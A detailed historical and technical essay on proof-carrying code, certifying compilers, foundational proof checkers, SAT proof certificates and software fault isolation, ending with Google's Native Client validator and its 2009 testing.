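The consumer checks proofs with a program that is part of the trusted computing base. Necula wrote the proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, a small language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin had designed for describing systems of logic. LF expressions have types, as in a programming language, but an LF type can contain a formula. For each formula *F*, an expression of type pf *F* is a proof of *F*.

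Each rule of inference becomes a constant with a type. One rule of ordinary logic permits a person who has proved *A* and has proved *B* to conclude *A* ∧ *B*. In LF it becomes a function that takes two formulas and a proof of each:

andi : for all formulas *A* and *B*, pf *A* → pf *B* → pf (*A* ∧ *B*)

If a producer applies this function to two proofs of *A* and presents the result as a proof of *A* ∧ *B*, the types do not match. The checker rejects the expression, just as a compiler rejects a program that passes a string to a function that takes a number.

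A proof of *A* ⇒ *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*, wrapped in another constant, impi. For example, this is the complete LF proof that *F* implies *F* ∧ *F*:

impi *F* (*F* ∧ *F*) (λ*x* : pf *F*. andi *F* *F* *x* *x*)

The symbol λ introduces a function whose argument, *x*, stands for an assumed proof of *F*. A proof may use an assumption only within the part that depends on it. LF enforces this without a special rule, because *x* is a local variable and does not exist outside its function.

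To validate a program, the consumer computes its verification condition and checks that the enclosed expression has the type pf of that condition. Necula proved that an expression of this type exists exactly when the condition has a proof under the policy's rules, following a similar theorem by LF's designers.

The checker can be small because LF has few constructs, chiefly variables, constants, functions and their application. The checker goes through the expression without searching for anything. Each policy's rules are in a separate list of constants, so the checker itself contains no information about processors, packets or lists. Necula used the same checker for both experiments and changed only that list of constants. He also removed a part of LF that could have made checking take exponentially long, which matters when a hostile producer chooses the input.

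LF proofs are repetitive. The short proof above contains six copies of *F*, although the formula it proves contains only three. According to Necula's chapter, a proof that joins *n* copies of *F* with "and" can contain up to *n*²/2 copies. He later had producers leave out most of these copies, and the checker filled them in from the verification condition during checking.

Even when the checker is small, the consumer has to trust every rule it uses, and a policy for a full programming language can have hundreds. One false rule might let a producer prove an unsafe program safe. In the 1997 paper, Necula admitted that he chose the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and added more as he needed them. Other researchers later had producers prove the typing rules from more basic principles, and *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) describes an attempt to build the smallest checker that would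 still be useful.

### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

Necula and Lee defined safety by means of an abstract machine. It works like the DEC Alpha processor, except that it checks before every load and store whether the policy permits the address. If the policy does not, the machine has no next step and is stuck. Their theorem concerns a program whose verification condition has a proof, starting in a state that satisfies the precondition. In every state that the abstract machine then reaches, one of two things is true:

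- the machine is at a `RET` and the postcondition holds, or
- the machine can take another step.

Such a program never gets stuck, so it never attempts a forbidden access. The abstract machine's checks would all succeed, so a real Alpha, which has no such checks, behaves in the same way. The proof shows, for each instruction, that if VC(*i*) is true in the current state, the machine can execute line *i*, and the formula for the next line is true in the new state.

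The guarantee also depends on the rest of the trusted computing base. In particular, the kernel must make the precondition true, the rules of inference must be sound, and the abstract machine must match the real processor in every respect that matters to the policy.

A small mismatch between the proof's arithmetic and the machine's would be enough to break the guarantee. The soundness proof in Necula's chapter treats register values as unbounded integers, though he acknowledges in a footnote that a more accurate model would use the machine's limited range. Suppose a program tests that *i* + 8 is no greater than a packet's length before reading the 8-byte word at position *i*. With unbounded integers and *i* ≥ 0, the test guarantees that the word lies inside the packet. On a 64-bit processor, however, a sender could choose *i* = 2⁶⁴ − 8. Then *i* + 8 wraps around to zero and passes the test,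 and the program reads the 8 bytes before the packet. The 1996 system did not have this flaw, because its rules used arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴.

The theorem also permits a program to run forever. A producer could send a loop consisting of the invariant "true" and a branch back to it. The verification condition is trivial to prove, and the program would hang the kernel without touching forbidden memory. Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy prevented this by allowing only forward branches.

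### Tampering with the code or the proof

Necula claimed that any attempt to alter the code or the proof is "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy". He argued that if an attacker changes the code, the verification condition normally changes with it, and the old proof no longer fits. An altered proof is either invalid or proves some other formula. If the attacker changes both so that the proof fits the new code, the new code is safe, because the theorem applies to it as to any other program.

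The argument works only because the consumer computes the verification condition itself, from the code it is about to run. If producers could supply the formula as well, an attacker could send a harmful program with a trivial formula, such as 1 = 1, and a valid proof of it.

In the packet-summing routine, for example, an attacker might change line 5 so that r0 moves forward by 16 bytes instead of 8. The formula would then require the kernel to allow reads beyond the packet's last word, and the proof would fail. If the attacker instead changes line 4 from `ADD r2, r3, r2` to `ADD r2, 1, r2`, the routine counts the words instead of adding them up. The verification condition does not involve r2, so it stays the same and the kernel accepts the altered program with the original proof. The kernel is safe, but the user gets a wrong total and no warning. A digital signature would have revealed the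 change. "Harmless" in Necula's claim refers only to the consumer's stated policy, and someone who relies on the program's output may need a signature as well.

Within those limits the claim is correct, so the producer's intent is irrelevant. The kernel requires the same proof whether the program comes from a careless programmer, a malicious one, or someone who intercepted it on the way.

The textbook chapter contains an error that software applying the chapter's own rules would have caught. Its sample program adds up a list, but line 12 as printed adds a list element to the running total and then loads a word from the resulting address, when it should only do the addition. The author missed the error too, since the accompanying list of the consumer's checks has no entry for this load. The rules require a proof that the address is readable, and no such proof exists because the running total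 can be any integer.

An attacker can still do harm that the policy allows. For example, the filter described earlier, which picks out packets containing passwords, would pass with a valid proof. The attacker can also look for bugs in the software that unpacks and checks proofs, since it has to process input from untrusted sources.

A consumer can prevent more kinds of harm with a richer policy. Necula's chapter gives the example of a program that may read local files and send data over the network, but may not send anything after reading a file. The consumer extends the calculation with an imaginary register that records which of these services the program has used. Each call to the sending service then adds the requirement that no read has come before it. The policy keeps the program from using the sending service to leak files it has read, but it also excludes a harmless program that reads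 its settings from a file and then fetches a web page. The consumer also has to think of the harm in advance and express it as a formula.

### Extending the ML runtime

Programs in ML often call functions written in C or assembly language, which can corrupt memory that the ML program relies on. Necula's 1997 experiment addressed this problem for TIL, a compiler for Standard ML. The policy described how TIL stores each type of value. A list, for instance, is either zero or the address of two words, which contain the first element and the rest of the list. Under one of the policy's rules, if *e* is a list and *e* ≠ 0, the program may read both words, and they have the expected types.

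Necula wrote an assembly-language function that adds up a list whose elements are integers or pairs of integers. He optimized its 14 machine instructions by hand, for example by reusing registers for values of different types. The loop's invariant stated only that one register held a list of the right type and another held an integer. For policies about types, the invariant usually gives only the types of the registers in use, which is information a compiler already has.

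Elf, a logic programming language based on LF, found the proof. The file containing the code and proof was smaller than a kilobyte. Checking it took much less time than a trusted optimizing compiler would have needed to produce the same function from ML source.

### The packet filters

For the 1996 experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. One filter handled ARP, the protocol computers use to find each other's hardware addresses on a local network.

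| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) | Memory to check (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find one. At first it often couldn't finish a proof until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. It stored these facts, and after a while it could find proofs for most practical filters without help.

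These filters ran faster than the interpreted and guarded filters, and twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of Modula-3, the language of SPIN's extensions. Compared with the Modula-3 version, the TCP filter saved enough time to make up for checking its proof after 10,500 packets, or about ten seconds of traffic.

These results partly reflect how Necula and Lee wrote the filters. They tuned the assembly code by hand, for example to load 8 bytes at a time, while a general-purpose compiler produced the Modula-3 versions. They gave the Modula-3 filters an extension for loading whole words, which made them 20 percent faster. But they had no way to tell the compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so it kept bounds checks that a proof made unnecessary.

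In the comparison with software fault isolation, the guarded filters had the advantage of a weaker policy. Necula and Lee assumed that each packet began at a multiple of 2,048 bytes and let these filters read the whole 2,048-byte block, even past the packet's end. The proof-carrying filters stayed within the packet's exact length and were still faster. Necula and Lee also attached proofs to the guarded filters, showing that the guards kept every access within bounds. The same checker validated these proofs in about the same time, so producers can combine the two methods.

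When kernel developers returned to the packet-filter problem, Linux came to use a verifier in the kernel to analyze programs in a bytecode called eBPF, rather than asking producers for proofs. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes how kernel extensions have since grown from simple packet filters into large programs for storage, networking and scheduling.

### Loops and the size of proofs

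None of the four filters contained a loop, but Necula and Lee also tried one program that did, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP packet's header. It ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel of their operating system, OSF/1. The file was 1,610 bytes long and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Their system could not find the loop's invariant, so they wrote it by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

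Proofs could also become too large. The rule for `BEQ` combines the formulas for both branches, so if the branches rejoin, the formula for the code after that point appears twice. Each further test can double the copies again. Extra invariants between the tests prevent this, because the calculation stops at each one, but the producer has to find them.

Necula doubted that general program verification would scale to programs of realistic size. He expected more from certifying compilers, which would produce the proof while translating the program. A compiler for a type-safe language has already checked the program's types, so it only has to carry that information through to the machine code. By 1997 he had built a certifying compiler for a small language, and he thought that extending the TIL compiler to do the same for all of Standard ML would be daunting.

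## Why proof-carrying code was not widely deployed, 1998 to 2010

Few programmers would write loop invariants by hand for a real program, so the future of proof-carrying code depended on the certifying compilers that Necula had begun to build.

### Compilers that write the proof

*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) presents Touchstone, a compiler that translates a type-safe subset of C into optimized machine code for the Alpha. The subset leaves out casts, pointer arithmetic and explicit freeing of memory. Every array carries its length, and the compiler adds a bounds check to each array access unless it can prove the check is unnecessary. A second program, the certifier, computes the verification condition and looks for a proof of it.

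The example function adds up the elements of an array *a*, using a counter *i* that starts at 0 and rises by 1 on each pass. Reading element *i* is safe if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* is less than the array's length. The loop's test ensures that *i* is less than the length. The compiler infers that *i* ≥ 0 because *i* starts at 0 and the loop only adds positive numbers to it. It then removes the bounds check and writes the invariant "*i* ≥ 0, and the total is an integer" into the machine code. The verification condition requires a proof that if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* is less than the length, the program may read address *a* + 4*i*. This follows from a single rule about arrays.

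The theorem prover only has to prove facts that the compiler has already proved. For example, when the compiler removes a bounds check, it has just proved the inequality that makes the check unnecessary.

Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight C programs, including image filters, quicksort and a decompression routine from gzip.

| Measure | Average over the eight programs |
|---|---|
| Size of the proof | 2.5 times the machine code |
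| Size of the annotations, mainly invariants | 30% of the machine code |
| Share of total time spent compiling | 72% |
| Share spent finding the proof | 22% |
| Share spent computing the verification condition | 3% |
| Share spent checking the proof | 3% |
| Speed of the finished program | about 10% faster than with GNU's compiler, 12% slower than with DEC's |

The compiler examined one function at a time, so in three cases the programmer had to add a one-line precondition stating, for example, that an argument was a valid array index. It also had to leave some bounds checks in the decompression routine and a string-search program. These programs take array indices from tables they built earlier, and proving those checks unnecessary would have required an invariant about the tables' contents. The prototype also did not support floating-point numbers, function pointers or recursive data structures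 such as linked lists.

The certifier caught many of the compiler developers' own mistakes, and they found only one that it missed. They finished the compiler in three person-months, though they reused the condition generator and proof checker from their earlier work.

At Cedilla Systems, a company in Pittsburgh, Colby, Lee and Necula applied the method to Java. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (2000) described their compiler, SpecialJ, which turned Java bytecode into machine code for Intel's x86 processors. SpecialJ put the proof in a separate section of an ordinary object file, so existing tools could load the file and ignore the proof. The compiler handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic, but not yet threads or the loading of classes at run time. The proofs were 10 to 40 percent as large as the code.

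Necula and Shree Rahul made proofs smaller still by replacing them with a string of bits, which they called an oracle. In most steps of a type-safety proof, only a few rules could apply. The producer sends nothing when only one rule fits, and a single bit to select between two. If a bit is wrong, it leads the checker to a rule that fails, and the checker rejects the program. Colby and colleagues expected the technique to reduce proofs to between 5 and 10 percent of the code's size. When Necula and Rahul published it in 2001, they reported an average of 12 percent for programs compiled from Java.

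### Types for assembly language

Greg Morrisett and colleagues at Cornell University did without a separate proof. In their typed assembly language, which they also presented in 1998, each label in the program states what types the registers must have when execution gets there. In simplified notation, this routine adds the numbers from r1 down to 1 to the total in r2:

```
loop: {r1: int, r2: int, r7: code{r2: int}}
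      beq  r1, done
      add  r2, r2, r1
      sub  r1, r1, 1
      jmp  loop
done: {r2: int, r7: code{r2: int}}
      jmp  r7
```

Register r7 holds the return address. Its type, `code{r2: int}`, means that the program may jump there when r2 holds an integer. The checker goes through the instructions after each label and, at every jump, compares the current register types with those the destination requires. If an attacker changed the last line to `jmp r1`, the checker would reject the program because r1 holds an integer, not a code address.

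The labels serve as loop invariants, much as Java's stack maps do for bytecode, but the instructions are close to those of a real processor. The compiler keeps the source program's types through every stage of translation instead of discarding them after the first. This approach gives up some flexibility. Necula and Lee pointed out that the types could not justify removing a bounds check, whereas Touchstone's proofs could. The consumer also has to trust the type checker, its rules and the assembler that translates the checked program into machine code.

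### A hole in SpecialJ's rules

SpecialJ's proofs also relied on typing rules, and one consequence of those rules was false. League (2002) observed in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* that most earlier work on compilers of this kind had dealt with functional languages or safe subsets of C. Java's objects were harder to describe.

In compiled Java, each object contains a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To call the method `distance` on an object, the machine code finds the object's table, gets the method's address from it, and calls that address with the object as a hidden argument. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) spelled out that, for this to be safe, the hidden argument must be the object that supplied the method, or at least belong to exactly the same class.

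SpecialJ's rules did not enforce this condition. Chen and Tarditi (2005), in *A Simple Typed Intermediate Language for Object-Oriented Languages*, explained the flaw and credited its discovery to League's doctoral thesis at Yale, where he worked with Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov. They gave an example with two classes. `Point` has one field, *x*. Its subclass `Point2D` adds a field *y*, and has its own version of `distance` that reads *y*. A hostile producer writes a function that takes two points, gets `distance` from the first and calls it with the second:

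1. The caller passes a `Point2D` as the first point, which the rules allow because every `Point2D` is also a `Point`.
2. The function gets `Point2D`'s version of `distance` from that object's table.
3. It calls this method with the second object, a plain `Point`.
4. The method reads *y* from an object that has no *y*, and gets whatever comes next in memory.

SpecialJ's rules recorded only that the method came from a `Point` and that the second object was a `Point`, so the call was well typed. If *y* were a reference to another object instead of a number, the program would then use that stray data as an address.

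A correct Java compiler never produces such a call, because a Java method call always passes the object whose method it looked up. But proof-carrying code is supposed to protect the consumer even when the producer writes machine code by hand. In this case, the condition generator and the proof checker could both work as designed, and the consumer could still accept an unsafe program with a valid proof.

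Chen and Tarditi fixed the problem by giving each object's exact class its own name in the type system. If the first object's exact class is α, a method from its table accepts only objects whose type is α or a subclass of α. The second object's exact class has a different name, β, so the checker rejects the call.

### Foundational proof-carrying code

Andrew Appel of Princeton University wanted to remove the typing rules from the trusted computing base. Researchers had proved typing rules sound on paper, but often for simplified versions of the systems they had built. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), he also objected to trusting the condition generator, which in Cedilla's system was 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator would make the consumer check a proof of the wrong formula.

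In Appel's version, the consumer trusts only general logic, arithmetic, a description of the processor and a definition of safety. The description gives the relation between the machine's state before and after each instruction. A program is safe if it never gets stuck, as with Necula and Lee's abstract machine, but the producer now has to prove this directly for each program because the consumer no longer computes a verification condition.

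Producers can still reason with types, but they have to define them and prove the rules. Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, showed how. On a machine where each address holds one word, the statement that *v* is a pair of type τ₁ × τ₂ stands for

readable(*v*) ∧ readable(*v* + 1) ∧ mem(*v*) has type τ₁ ∧ mem(*v* + 1) has type τ₂

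In Necula's system, the consumer had to accept as an axiom that a program may read both words of a pair. Here, that rule follows from the definition of a pair. A false rule like SpecialJ's would do no harm, because the producer could not prove it.

Writing to memory causes more difficulty, because a statement about types describes memory at one moment and any later write might make it false. Appel and Felty added the set of addresses already in use to their definition of a type. New data goes outside that set, so it cannot overwrite the old. This works only if the program never changes a value after creating it. Their first model therefore excluded assignments to the fields of an object, which Java programs make all the time. In 2002, Appel and other colleagues published a model that allowed these assignments.

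The result was a much smaller trusted computing base, according to the figures in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*.

| System | Trusted lines of code |
|---|---|
| Several Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| SpecialJ | 36,000 |
| Foundational checker | 2,668 |

The foundational checker has 2,668 lines. The C program that checks proofs takes up 803 of them, and the other 1,865 are definitions and axioms, most of which describe the Sparc processor. The first browsers with Java averaged one security bug in every 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would contain about twelve security bugs and the foundational checker about one, though a line of logic is hardly comparable to a line of C.

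The checker's designers assumed that an attacker would search both the checker and the C compiler used to build it for a bug that a false proof could exploit. The checker uses no library functions and calls the operating system only to read the input and to exit. It compiles to 3,900 instructions, few enough for a patient person to compare with the C source.

Someone still had to prove everything the consumer no longer trusted, and a full-scale typed assembly language has about a thousand rules. A sample proof of lemmas for use in later proofs about Sparc programs was 287,285 lines long and took 9.4 seconds to check on a 1 GHz Pentium III. The designers planned to have producers send the proof of the typing rules once. A simple interpreter, which would add 366 lines to the checker, would then check each program against those rules.

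*Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) described the first complete system, which compiled the core of ML to Sparc machine code. Its soundness proof was "nearly complete" five years after Appel and Felty's paper, and more than a dozen people had worked on the project. SpecialJ handled most of a widely used language, which the Princeton system did not, so comparing line counts overstates the foundational approach's advantage. Still, Appel's group showed that the trusted part could be more than ten times smaller, though achieving this took specialists years of work.

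### Weighing the explanations

Proofs of type safety had acceptable overhead. Touchstone spent about a third as long on certification as on compilation, and the consumer did very little of that work. The method also scaled to a large compiler at Microsoft. Condit, Chen and colleagues (2008) reported in *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* that the compiler's typed assembly code ran only 2.3 percent slower than the untyped version. Compilation took 82.8 percent longer, which is a nuisance for developers but does not justify abandoning a useful security measure.

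Stronger properties were harder to prove. The Touchstone compiler could not prove that every array access in a decompression routine was safe, because the proof needed invariants that no compiler could be expected to find. People had to find them, at least until AI models began to write such proofs. In practice, the difficulty of producing proofs limited certifying compilers to type safety and simple facts about arrays.

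Type safety alone gave users little reason to adopt proof-carrying code, because Java already offered it. Cedilla's demonstration compared three versions of a graphics program: safe but slow bytecode, fast but unsafe compiled C, and certified machine code that was both fast and safe. But a Java virtual machine could also translate bytecode into machine code on arrival, with a just-in-time compiler. The consumer then had to trust that compiler, which Appel and Felty thought could run to a million lines and could not possibly be free of bugs. Most users never noticed this drawback, and a proof of type safety would not have stopped most of the applet attacks they did notice.

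Researchers did try to prove more useful properties. Colby and colleagues hoped to limit a program's use of time and memory. *A Program Logic for Resources* (Aspinall, Beringer and colleagues, 2006) presents a logic, designed for proof-carrying code, for proving such limits for a simplified form of Java bytecode. From 2005 to 2009, the European Union funded MOBIUS, a project to bring proof-carrying code for security and resource policies to Java on mobile phones and other devices. None of this work led to a format that phone makers required for the programs they accepted.

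In 2004, Elvira Albert, Germán Puebla and Manuel Hermenegildo proposed abstraction-carrying code to reduce the work that stronger policies required. The producer runs a static analysis, which calculates approximate facts about a program, such as the range of values a variable can have. The certificate is the final table of facts, and the consumer confirms in one pass that each follows from the others. This extends the idea behind Java's stack maps from types to any property that an automatic analysis can establish. It reduces the consumer's work, but the analysis still has to be precise enough to prove the policy, and the consumer has to trust the analysis's rules.

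Producers and consumers also had to agree on a policy, a logic, a set of rules and a memory layout for data, for each kind of processor, before anyone could ship a certified program. Appel and Felty complained that typing rules in the policy would force everyone to use "a single programming language and a single compiler". Foundational proof-carrying code removed that restriction in principle, but a producer with a new type system then had to prove it sound. According to Chen and Tarditi, the complexity of existing type systems had kept the approach out of compilers for object-oriented languages. They thought that compiler writers who were not type theorists should be able to understand the type system.

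A single company could avoid these negotiations by controlling both the compiler and the system that runs its output, as Sun did with stack maps. But such a company has less need for a proof, since it can compile the program itself or sign the result.

These explanations are complementary. Proofs of anything beyond type safety took too much work, and for type safety alone the existing systems were good enough for most buyers. Software companies therefore had little reason to negotiate a common standard. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from what the systems could do rather than from companies that considered proof-carrying code and rejected it. The hole in SpecialJ's rules probably mattered less, since people used Java's verifier even though it had worse ones.

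### Where checked certificates caught on

Certificates did become routine for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical constraints. Engineers use them, for example, to look for errors in chip designs. Anyone can check the values a solver finds by substituting them into the constraints, but if the solver reports that there are none, the user has to trust a complicated, heavily optimized program or ask for a proof.

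Suppose the constraints are "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*". The solver's proof has two steps. The first step adds the constraint "*a*", which can be checked by assuming that *a* is false. Then "*a* or *b*" requires *b* to be true and "*a* or not *b*" requires it to be false, so *a* must be true. The second step is a contradiction, because when *a* is true, the last two constraints require *b* to be both true and false. Each step of a longer proof can be checked in a similarly mechanical way.

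The SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, requires solvers in its main track to supply a proof when they report that a problem has no solution. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced such a proof, about 200 terabytes long, to settle a question about Pythagorean triples. SAT solvers had advantages that proof-carrying code lacked. Everyone wrote the constraints in the same format and wanted a proof of the same kind of statement. The solver derives new constraints during its search anyway, so it can produce the proof by writing them down.

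Researchers have also returned to machine code. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype service that checks programs against a choice of policies. Anyone may analyze a program and submit assertions about it, much as a producer supplied invariants to Necula and Lee's kernel. A small validator checks the assertions against the meaning of the instructions, and another trusted component generates the formulas that the policy requires. Software fault isolation took about 600 extra lines of code, and a defence against one attack on Intel processors took about 80. For software fault isolation, the trusted code specific to the policy was 72 percent smaller than in VeriWASM, a checker built for that purpose.

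AGORA offers a reward to anyone who can show that one of the remaining formulas is false, and records the outcome on a blockchain. Using rewards instead of requiring proofs keeps theorem provers, which have their own bugs, out of the trusted computing base. But a formula may be false even if nobody claims the reward, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that enough honest and capable people are looking.

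## Native Client: machine code confined by a small validator, 2009 to 2017

While proof-carrying code remained a research topic, Google built Native Client, which ran untrusted machine code in a web browser without requiring a proof. It used software fault isolation, a technique slightly older than proof-carrying code. The code producer's compiler added guards, and a small validator in the browser checked that none was missing.

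### Masking addresses

Large programs such as databases often run extensions that other people wrote. Giving each extension its own process protects the rest of the program, but calls between processes are slow. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) proposed confining extensions inside the program's own process instead. On a DECstation, a call into a confined extension took 1.1 microseconds, while sending one byte to another process and back took 205 microseconds.

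They gave each extension one segment of memory for code and another for data, placed so that all addresses in a segment begin with the same digits. Suppose that an extension's data occupies the hexadecimal addresses da000000 to daffffff. Before each store to a computed address, the compiler inserts two instructions, shown here in simplified form:

```
and    r20, r5, 0x00ffffff     clear the first two digits
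or     r20, r20, 0xda000000    replace them with da
store  r6, (r20)               store r6 at the resulting address
```

If r5 contains da34abcd, the guard changes nothing. If r5 contains 1234abcd, the store goes to da34abcd, so a faulty or hostile extension damages only its own data. The guard does not report the error. A longer version that stops the program when the address is out of bounds is more useful for debugging, but slower.

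A hostile extension might try to skip the guard by jumping directly to the store. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues reserved register r20, which only guard instructions may change. Wherever the program jumps, r20 therefore already holds an address in the extension's own data. Computed jumps use a second reserved register in the same way. A verifier checks these rules when it loads the extension.

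Guarding only stores and jumps slowed a set of test programs by about 4 percent on average. Guarding loads as well raised the slowdown to 22 percent on one machine and 18 percent on another. But without guards on loads, an extension can read everything in the process, which would be unacceptable in a browser that holds the user's passwords.

### Instructions inside other instructions

Wahbe and colleagues worked with MIPS and Alpha processors, on which every instruction is four bytes long and starts at an address divisible by four. On the x86 processors in most personal computers, an instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long and start at any address. For example, the five bytes `b8 cd 80 00 00` put the number 32,973 in register eax. If the processor starts one byte later, it reads `cd 80`, which is a request to the Linux kernel. A verifier that decodes the program from the beginning finds only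 the harmless instruction. Checking what the processor would do from every possible starting byte is infeasible.

McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), solved this problem with a tool called PittSFIeld. It divides the code into 16-byte chunks and adds no-ops, instructions that do nothing, so that no instruction crosses a chunk boundary. A guard before each computed jump clears the last four bits of the target address, so the jump can only go to the start of a chunk. If a guard and the store it protects are in the same chunk, no jump can reach the store without running the guard. This removes the need for reserved registers, which was useful because the x86 had few registers to spare.

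PittSFIeld slowed twelve standard test programs by an average of 21 percent when it did not guard loads. Much of the slowdown came from the no-ops, which take time to execute and crowd useful instructions out of the processor's cache.

McCamant and Morrisett also showed why the consumer should not trust the compiler. Two earlier systems for the x86 had relied on the C compiler to keep the stack pointer, which marks the top of the stack, inside the program's own data. A short, legal C function could defeat them by repeatedly reserving stack space until the stack pointer reached an address the attacker chose. It then called another function, and the machine wrote that function's arguments to the address. In PittSFIeld, a separate verifier checks the finished machine code, so it does not matter how the producer made it.

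McCamant (2006), in *A Machine-Checked Safety Proof for a CISC-Compatible SFI Technique*, proved that code which passes these checks never performs an unsafe operation. The proof covered a simplified processor with about a dozen instruction forms. He pointed out that readers judging such a result need to study the processor model, because the computer has already checked the proof. Other researchers later found several bugs in PittSFIeld's decoder, which works out where each instruction starts and ends.

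### Native Client's validator

Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) described in *Native Client* how Google adapted these ideas for the browser. A web page could load a module of x86 machine code from any site without asking the user, as it would with JavaScript.

The first version used memory segments, a feature of 32-bit x86 processors. The browser set a few segment registers to give each module a 256-megabyte segment, and the processor then checked every load, store and jump against its limits. These hardware checks served the same purpose as the masks in Wahbe and colleagues' system and protected against stray reads as well as writes. The validator still had to make sure that the module never changed the segment registers, called the operating system directly or jumped into the middle of an instruction.

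Google used blocks of 32 bytes, usually called bundles. The guard on a computed jump clears the last five bits of the target address:

```
and  eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp  eax
```

Native Client forbids the ordinary instruction for returning from a function, because that instruction takes its target from the stack, where another thread could change the address after the guard had masked it. The compiler instead moves the return address into a register and uses the guarded jump.

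The validator makes two passes over the code:

1. It decodes the instruction at the first byte.
2. It rejects the module if the instruction is forbidden or crosses a bundle boundary.
3. If the instruction is a computed jump or call, the validator rejects the module unless the instruction just before it masks the same register and is in the same bundle. It adds the address of any other instruction to a list of permitted targets.
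4. It moves forward by the length of the instruction and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the end.
5. In the second pass, it looks up the target of every jump or call to a fixed address, and rejects the module if the target is not on the list.

The following bundle contains the `mov` instruction with a hidden kernel request. Addresses count from the start of the bundle.

| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
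|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `b8 cd 80 00 00` | `mov eax, 32973` | puts 32,973 in eax |
| 5 | `49` | `dec ecx` | subtracts 1 from ecx |
| 6 | `75 f8` | `jne 0` | goes to address 0 unless ecx is now zero |
| 8 | `83 e3 e0` | `and ebx, 0xffffffe0` | clears the last five bits of ebx |
| 11 | `ff e3` | `jmp ebx` | goes to the address in ebx |
| 13 to 31 | `90`, 19 times | `nop` | does nothing |

In the first pass, the validator puts 0, 5, 6, 8 and the addresses of the no-ops on the list. It leaves out 11, the address of a computed jump, after confirming that the instruction before it masks ebx. In the second pass, it finds that the jump at address 6 goes to 0, which is on the list, so it accepts the code. If the program puts 1 in ebx to reach the hidden request, the mask turns the 1 into 0.

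Suppose an attacker changes the byte `f8` to `f9`, so that the jump at address 6 goes to address 1. The instruction lengths stay the same, and the first pass finds nothing wrong. In the second pass, the validator finds that 1 is not on the list and rejects the code. It would also reject a jump to 11, which would skip the mask.

Yee and colleagues proved by hand that a module that passes validation can execute only instructions the validator has decoded. A program can reach an instruction in three ways. If it continues from the previous instruction, it reaches the next one the validator decoded. If it jumps to a fixed address, the second pass has checked the target. If it takes a computed jump, the mask makes the target a multiple of 32, and a decoded instruction starts there because no instruction crosses a bundle boundary. The segment limit stops the program from leaving its code, and the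 operating system prevents the module from changing that code after validation.

### What the browser had to trust

The validator had fewer than 600 C statements and compiled to about 6,000 bytes. It checked roughly 30 megabytes of code per second, much faster than most users could download it.

Google supplied a version of the GNU compiler that inserted the masks and no-ops, with changes to fewer than 1,000 lines. Nobody had to trust this compiler, because the validator would reject the module if a mask was missing. Producers could also use another compiler or write assembly language by hand. The guards made the code's safety easy to check, so the producer did not need to send a separate certificate.

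The validator could be so small because its policy was weak. Touchstone and SpecialJ aimed at type safety, whereas Native Client let a module corrupt its own data and jump to any bundle in its own code. An attacker who found a bug in a legitimate module could take over the module but would still be confined to the sandbox.

To be useful, confined code needs a host interface, the functions through which it can affect anything outside the sandbox. Native Client's service runtime provided this interface, which let modules request memory, start threads and exchange messages with JavaScript. Modules could not open files on the user's disk, and they could reach the network only through JavaScript, under the browser's usual restrictions. The trusted computing base included the runtime, the browser plug-in and the code that carried messages. To avoid relying on the validator alone, Google ran each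 module in a separate process and added an outer sandbox that restricted what the process could request from the operating system.

### Speed

Yee and colleagues measured how much the guards slowed 16 standard programs, without the outer sandbox. The average slowdown was less than 5 percent. Two programs ran slightly faster, and the worst case, a Perl interpreter, ran 13 percent slower. Where the slowdown was significant, alignment caused most of it, and the padding made the GNU C compiler 57 percent larger. The game Quake ran at 144 frames a second in the sandbox and 143 outside it.

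Existing programs needed few changes. A video decoder of about 11,000 lines needed roughly twenty extra lines of C, more than half of them to handle errors. Porting a physics library took a couple of hours.

Google later extended Native Client to ARM and 64-bit x86 processors. Neither had suitable segments, so the compiler had to insert masks for stores too. The average overhead was still below 5 percent on ARM and 7 percent on 64-bit x86.

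### The 2009 contest

Google's early tests with random instructions and altered programs exposed critical defects. Some combinations of prefixes (optional bytes that modify an instruction) made the processor hang until someone switched the machine off. Google then changed the validator to accept only prefixes known to be useful.

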